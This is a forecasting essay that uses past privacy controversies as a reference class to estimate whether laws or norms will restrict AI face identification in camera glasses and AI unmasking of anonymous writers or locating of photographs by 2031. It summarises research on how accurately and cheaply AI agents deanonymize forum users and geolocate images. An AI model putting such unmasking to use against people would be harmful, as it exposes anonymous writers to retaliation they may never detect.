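Forecasters often start with how frequently something happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class, then adjust for what is different this time. The snapshot camera, caller ID, plate readers and the other cases here can serve as a reference class for AI, but there are too few of them to give more than a rough starting probability.

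### Four questions instead of one

"Will people get used to AI identifying strangers?" is too vague to forecast, because people could still disagree about the answer in 2031. It works better as four questions:

1. Will at least one state or national government restrict the practice by law within five years?
2. Will that law still be in force five years later?
3. Will the practice become less common?
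4. Will the share of people who object to it fall?

Bans, milder rules such as a right to opt out, and rulings by courts with authority over a whole state or country all count as restrictions. The four answers can differ for the same practice. For example, AI-made sexual images have led to laws but have not become rarer, and Google Glass disappeared from shops without any law against it.

The five years should start when the particular use became practical, which may be long after the underlying technology did. Counted this way, New York's 1903 statute on portraits in advertising took about three years instead of fifteen.

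### Coding the cases

The table shows the answers to three of the questions for ten cases, and some features that might affect those answers. "Identifiable victim" means opponents could point to particular people the practice harmed, or was likely to harm, in its first few years. "Noticeable" means people could tell when the practice was happening to them.

| Case and starting year | Direct benefit to person exposed | Identifiable victim | Noticeable | Cheap opt-out | Sexual content | State or private use | Organised beneficiary | Law within five years | Practice declined | Objection fell |
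|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur snapshots, 1888 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Private | Camera makers | No | No | Probably |
| Strangers' portraits in adverts, about 1900 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Private | Advertisers | Yes | Probably | No |
| Caller ID, 1988 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Private | Phone companies | Yes | No | Unclear |
| RFID tags in clothes, 2003 | No | No | No | No | No | Private | Retailers | No? | No | Unclear |
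| Police plate readers, about 2006 | No | No | No | No | No | State | Police, suppliers | No? | No | No |
| Companies' face and fingerprint scans, about 2008 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Private | Technology companies | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Google Glass, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Private | Google | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Geofence warrants, 2016 | No | No | No | Yes | No | State | Police | No | Yes | Unclear |
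| Police live facial recognition, 2016 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | State | Police, suppliers | Yes | No | No |
| AI-made sexual images, about 2023 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Private | App makers | Yes | No | Unclear |

The two entries marked "No?" are uncertain, because one obscure statute in any of the fifty states would make the answer "yes". Wiretapping and phone location records have no row because it is hard to say when either became common.

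Having an identifiable victim seems to matter most. Four of the five cases that had one led to a law within five years, compared with one of the five that didn't. But knowing that a case ended in a law makes it easier to see victims in it. With caller ID, opponents mostly warned about what might happen to women phoning from shelters. If caller ID were counted as having no identifiable victim, the split would be three of four against two of six, a much weaker contrast.

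Practices may also be more likely to lead to a law if people can notice them. Four of the six practices that people could at least partly notice led to a law, compared with one of the four they couldn't. We can't use the table to estimate the effect of an organised beneficiary, because every case has one. It also provides little evidence about the effect of sexual content, because only one case is entirely sexual.

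### From counts to starting probabilities

We can turn these counts into probabilities by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first by the second. Five of the ten practices led to a law, so the starting probability is (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50%. The additions matter more when the count is lopsided. If four out of four cases had led to a law, the raw share would give a fifth case a 100% chance of doing the same, while this method gives it 83%.

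| Outcome | Count | Starting probability | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law within five years | 5 of 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Law survives five more years | 7 of 10 | 67% | 44% to 86% |
| Practice declines | 3 of 10 | 33% | 14% to 56% |
| Objection falls | 1 of 4 | 33% | 8% to 66% |

The survival figure comes from the ten bans on police facial recognition that governments passed between 2019 and 2021. Seven appear to still be in force, though two of those are weaker than they were. The last row leaves out the six cases where the evidence on objection is unclear.

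The ranges are wide because there are only ten cases. Someone who started with no idea of the true rate and treated the cases as independent should be 90% confident that between 27% and 73% of such practices lead to a law. The results also depend on how the cases are coded, since changing the two doubtful entries to "yes" would raise the first probability from 50% to 67%.

Multiplying the first two probabilities gives a one-in-three chance that a new practice leads to a lasting law. Laws also seem more common than declines. Of the three practices that declined, only the use of strangers' portraits in advertising declined because of a law. In one of the other cases, Google stopped selling Glass to the public. In the other, it moved users' location data onto their own devices before the Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants.

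### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting websites have asked several questions about privacy and AI laws. On the Metaculus question *Will facial recognition be banned in at least 3 more U.S. cities*, 109 forecasters put the chance of this happening in 2020 at 87%, and it happened.

Questions about national or European action have mostly resolved "no". In April 2021, Good Judgment Open asked about limits on buying face recognition technology with US federal money in *Before 1 January 2022, will an executive order be signed* (2021), and about facial recognition in Europe in *Will the EU establish a moratorium or ban* (2021). Neither the executive order nor the EU moratorium or ban came in time. Metaculus' *Will the Senate Commerce committee reach an agreement on preemption* resolved "no" for 2022 because senators had not agreed on whether a federal privacy law should override state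 laws. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* AI resolved "no" at the end of 2025.

The crowd's final forecasts on these four questions were all 0% or 1%, but that isn't very impressive because the deadlines had nearly arrived by then. The questions also covered short periods. The two from 2021 allowed less than nine months, and the EU did restrict live facial recognition three years later.

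Experts and campaigners were too optimistic about federal action. In 2019 the AI policy adviser Mutale Nkonde predicted that city bans on facial recognition would soon spread to the states and then to the federal government (Biometric Update, *AI policy advisor says facial recognition bans could spread to states*). Nkonde was right about the states, at least for a while. Two years later, Biometric Update's *Campaigners predict U.S. federal facial recognition regulation* reported that campaigners expected new federal legislation soon, but there was still no federal limit on funding at the end of that year.

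Forecasters can also overestimate hostility in the middle of a backlash. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. news articles about facial recognition* (2020) asked how much of the coverage would be negative that summer, when protests over policing were at their height. The crowd thought it more likely than not that over half would be negative, but the actual share was between 40% and 50%.

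### Where the counts could mislead

The biggest problem is that people are more likely to remember practices that caused a fight. Businesses could identify callers to toll-free numbers for years with hardly any opposition, and few people would think to include this in a list of privacy controversies. If we added ten more quiet practices like it, none of which led to a law, the count would be 5 of 20, and the starting probability would fall from 50% to 27%. This matters a lot for a practice that most people have never heard of, but less for one that is already controversial, such as face identification in glasses, because it should be compared with other controversial practices.

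The cases also influenced each other. Georgia's judges adopted the reasoning of a dissenting judge in New York, and the EU put its ban on nudification tools into the same act that restricts live facial recognition. The ten cases therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. If they provided only as much as four independent cases, two of which led to a law, the starting probability would still be 50%, but the range would widen to between 19% and 81%.

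Most of the cases are American. The United States has fifty state legislatures, and so many chances to pass a first law, but its constitution also makes it easier to challenge a law that restricts speech. European regulators can often act under the GDPR without a new law, so counting new laws may miss some of the pushback there.

AI may also spread faster and cost less than anything in the table. Eastman took seventeen years to sell 1.2 million cameras, whereas Grok made an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days. Legislators can respond faster too, and the EU's ban took effect within a year of the Grok episode. But a practice that spreads in weeks can do most of its damage well within five years.

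### First example: face identification in glasses

Will a US state, a European country or the EU have passed a law by 5 December 2031 that specifically stops camera glasses from identifying people without their consent? A law with exceptions, such as one for blind wearers, would count, but a general biometric law like Illinois's would not.

The starting probability is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Several recent events should raise it. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would forbid wearable devices to identify non-users from their biometric data, which is almost exactly the law in question. Louisiana has already passed a milder law that, with some exceptions, requires wearers to tell people they are talking to when the glasses are recording or transcribing.

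Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on smart glasses, citing facial recognition among the risks, according to Soares's *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (2026). In its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, calls face and voice recognition in glasses a "high risk" to people's rights in public spaces. It also explains that the GDPR covers the companies that make the glasses but not wearers who use them for purely personal purposes. That exemption gives legislators a reason to write more specific rules.

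Other events make a new law look less likely. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version of a California bill on wearable recording devices. He said that its definition of a wearable device was too broad and that California already bans secret recording in private places, according to Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*. The state Senate had voted 30–8 for an early version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026). At the committee's request, the bill's author then added a requirement that the devices show clearly when they are recording. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had opposed the bill. In the EU, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, has expressed confidence in the existing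 rules.

ITIF, which published the panic cycle report in 2015, sees the same pattern here. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, argues that calls for new rules on the glasses are premature, but suggests governments could restrict accessories, such as covers for the recording light, that defeat the glasses' safeguards.

Overall, this evidence seems about four times as likely if such a law is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying even odds by four gives 4 to 1, or 80%. The factor of four is a judgement, and a factor of two would give 67%. It would also be reasonable to start lower, because Meta hasn't launched the feature and there are few identifiable victims yet. Cases without an identifiable victim give a starting probability of 29%, which the same evidence raises to 62%. A forecast of 75% seems about right, since dozens of legislatures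 could each pass the first law.

If the law has a 67% chance of lasting five more years, the chance that it both passes and survives is 50%. The chance that the US Congress passes a ban by 2031 is much lower, perhaps 10%, because predictions of federal action have often failed.

The third question needs rewording, because a practice that has hardly begun can't decline. The closest equivalent is whether, in 2031, a large company will be selling glasses in the United States that identify strangers without their consent. The chance is perhaps 40%, since companies clearly want to build such glasses but could get much of the benefit by identifying only people who have consented. For the fourth question, there is little reason yet to change the starting estimate of a 33% chance that objection will fall.

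### Second example: naming anonymous writers and locating photographs

People who write anonymously online have mostly relied on the effort it would take to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that AI has removed much of that protection. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed directly identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for the person's identity.

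The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The agent took minutes to do work that could take an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues point out that investigators could already use the same clues, so the main change is the cost.

These users were easier to identify than most because they had published their real names and weren't trying to hide. The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, identifying between 25% and 52% of them. In a more realistic test using partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, it apparently identified nine of them, although the researchers couldn't fully confirm the matches.

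AI can also work out where someone took a photograph. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that models were 61% accurate on pictures like those people post on social media, but poor on generic street views. *GeoShield* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's model o3 found the right street, or close to it, in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which o3 far outperformed non-experts on privacy-sensitive photographs. Today's models are probably better than the ones in these studies.

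A norm against these uses could take several forms, some much more likely than others. The least likely is that people will use AI this way less in 2031 than they do now. The starting probability for a decline is 33%, but two of the table's three declines happened because a single company, Google, withdrew or changed its own product. Many companies now sell capable models. They could train their models to refuse, and the agent did refuse or give no answer for 22 of the 33 scientists. But people can download models and run them on their own computers, where a company's refusals are easier to avoid. A forecast of 10% seems reasonable.

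A specific law is somewhat more likely. People can't tell when somebody is using AI to identify them, and of the four practices in the table that people couldn't notice, only one led to a law within five years. That gives a starting probability of (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 33%, which is odds of 1 to 2. The odds should be lower than that because the table probably leaves out other unnoticeable practices that never led to a law, and because the law would be hard to write when journalists and police sometimes have good reasons to trace an anonymous writer or a photograph. Halving the odds gives 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that a US state, a European country or the EU will specifically restrict either use by 2031.

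Disapproval is much more likely than either. There is perhaps an 85% chance that most adults in a national survey in 2031 would call it wrong to use AI to unmask an anonymous writer without a good reason. On Nissenbaum's account, people who post anonymously share their words on the condition that readers don't learn who they are. But the survey's wording would matter a great deal, and a question that mentioned online abusers could easily get the opposite result.

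The most likely outcome is therefore a norm that most people support but many secretly break, like the norm against reading a stranger's phone screen on a train.

Better defences could reduce the harm even without a law. Researchers are developing ways to alter photographs so that models can't tell where they were taken. *VeilLens* (2026) uses a strict test that counts any guess within 10 kilometres as a failure. If phones applied such a tool automatically, people would have an easy way to opt out, though it wouldn't help with pictures already online. Text is harder to protect, because the details that identify a writer are often what makes a post worth reading.

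### Violations the victim never discovers

Suppose a nurse anonymously criticises her hospital online, and a manager uses AI to identify her. A few months later, she doesn't get a promotion. She doesn't know that anyone identified her, and may well assume that another candidate was better.

To push back, she would have to notice the harm, connect it to the post, find out who unmasked her, and know where to complain. If one in five people got through each step, 10,000 identifications would produce only 16 complaints. A legislator who saw only 16 complaints might conclude that few people minded.

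Camera glasses have a milder version of this problem. Soares reports a study by HateAid, a German campaign group, in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65% couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

Outsiders can sometimes discover a violation that its victims haven't noticed. Meta's face recognition code was on 50 million phones when WIRED reported it, and the company removed the code a day later (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Records of police searches also revealed violations, which contributed to the backlash against plate readers. But if a manager used AI to unmask an employee, the evidence would be in the AI company's private logs or on the manager's own computer, where journalists are unlikely to find it. Such violations could continue for years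 without people accepting or resisting them, because few would know about them.

### What should change these forecasts

Some events would be good reasons to revise the numbers:

- **A court decision on sales.** Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, and Soares reports that a ruling is due by 24 December 2026. An order to stop would show that existing law can restrict the glasses. It would make a sales ban elsewhere more likely, but might also make a new law seem less necessary.
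- **Progress on the Pennsylvania bill.** If the full House and Senate passed it with the rule on biometric identification intact, the 75% forecast should rise to at least 90%. A narrower bill in California that met Newsom's objections would also help.
- **A well-known victim.** A stalking case in which the attacker used AI to unmask or locate someone could easily double the odds of a law against doing so.
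- **A launch without an outcry.** If a large company began naming strangers through its glasses and few people objected within a year, even after wide publicity, a ban would be less likely and habituation more so.
- **Changes to the GDPR.** EU governments support changes that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data and would leave people without an unconditional right to object. Adopting them would suggest that Europe is loosening its rules in general.
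- **Repeated surveys.** A yearly survey of the same people that separated acceptance from resignation would be the best evidence on whether objection is falling.
- **Disclosure by AI companies.** Regular figures on how often users try to identify people, and how often models refuse, would show whether the practice is growing.

Some more visible events, such as rising sales of camera glasses, deserve less weight. Bans at particular venues are also weak evidence, because a school or courtroom can ban a device that nearly everyone accepts on the street. New York banned AI glasses from its state courthouses in July 2026, and the courts of England and Wales followed in August, according to Workplace Privacy Report. But New York's courts also forbid visitors to film with their phones. LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns About Smart Glasses Catch Legislators' Eyes* reports that many of the state bills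 on smart glasses, including the one Utah passed, deal only with schools.
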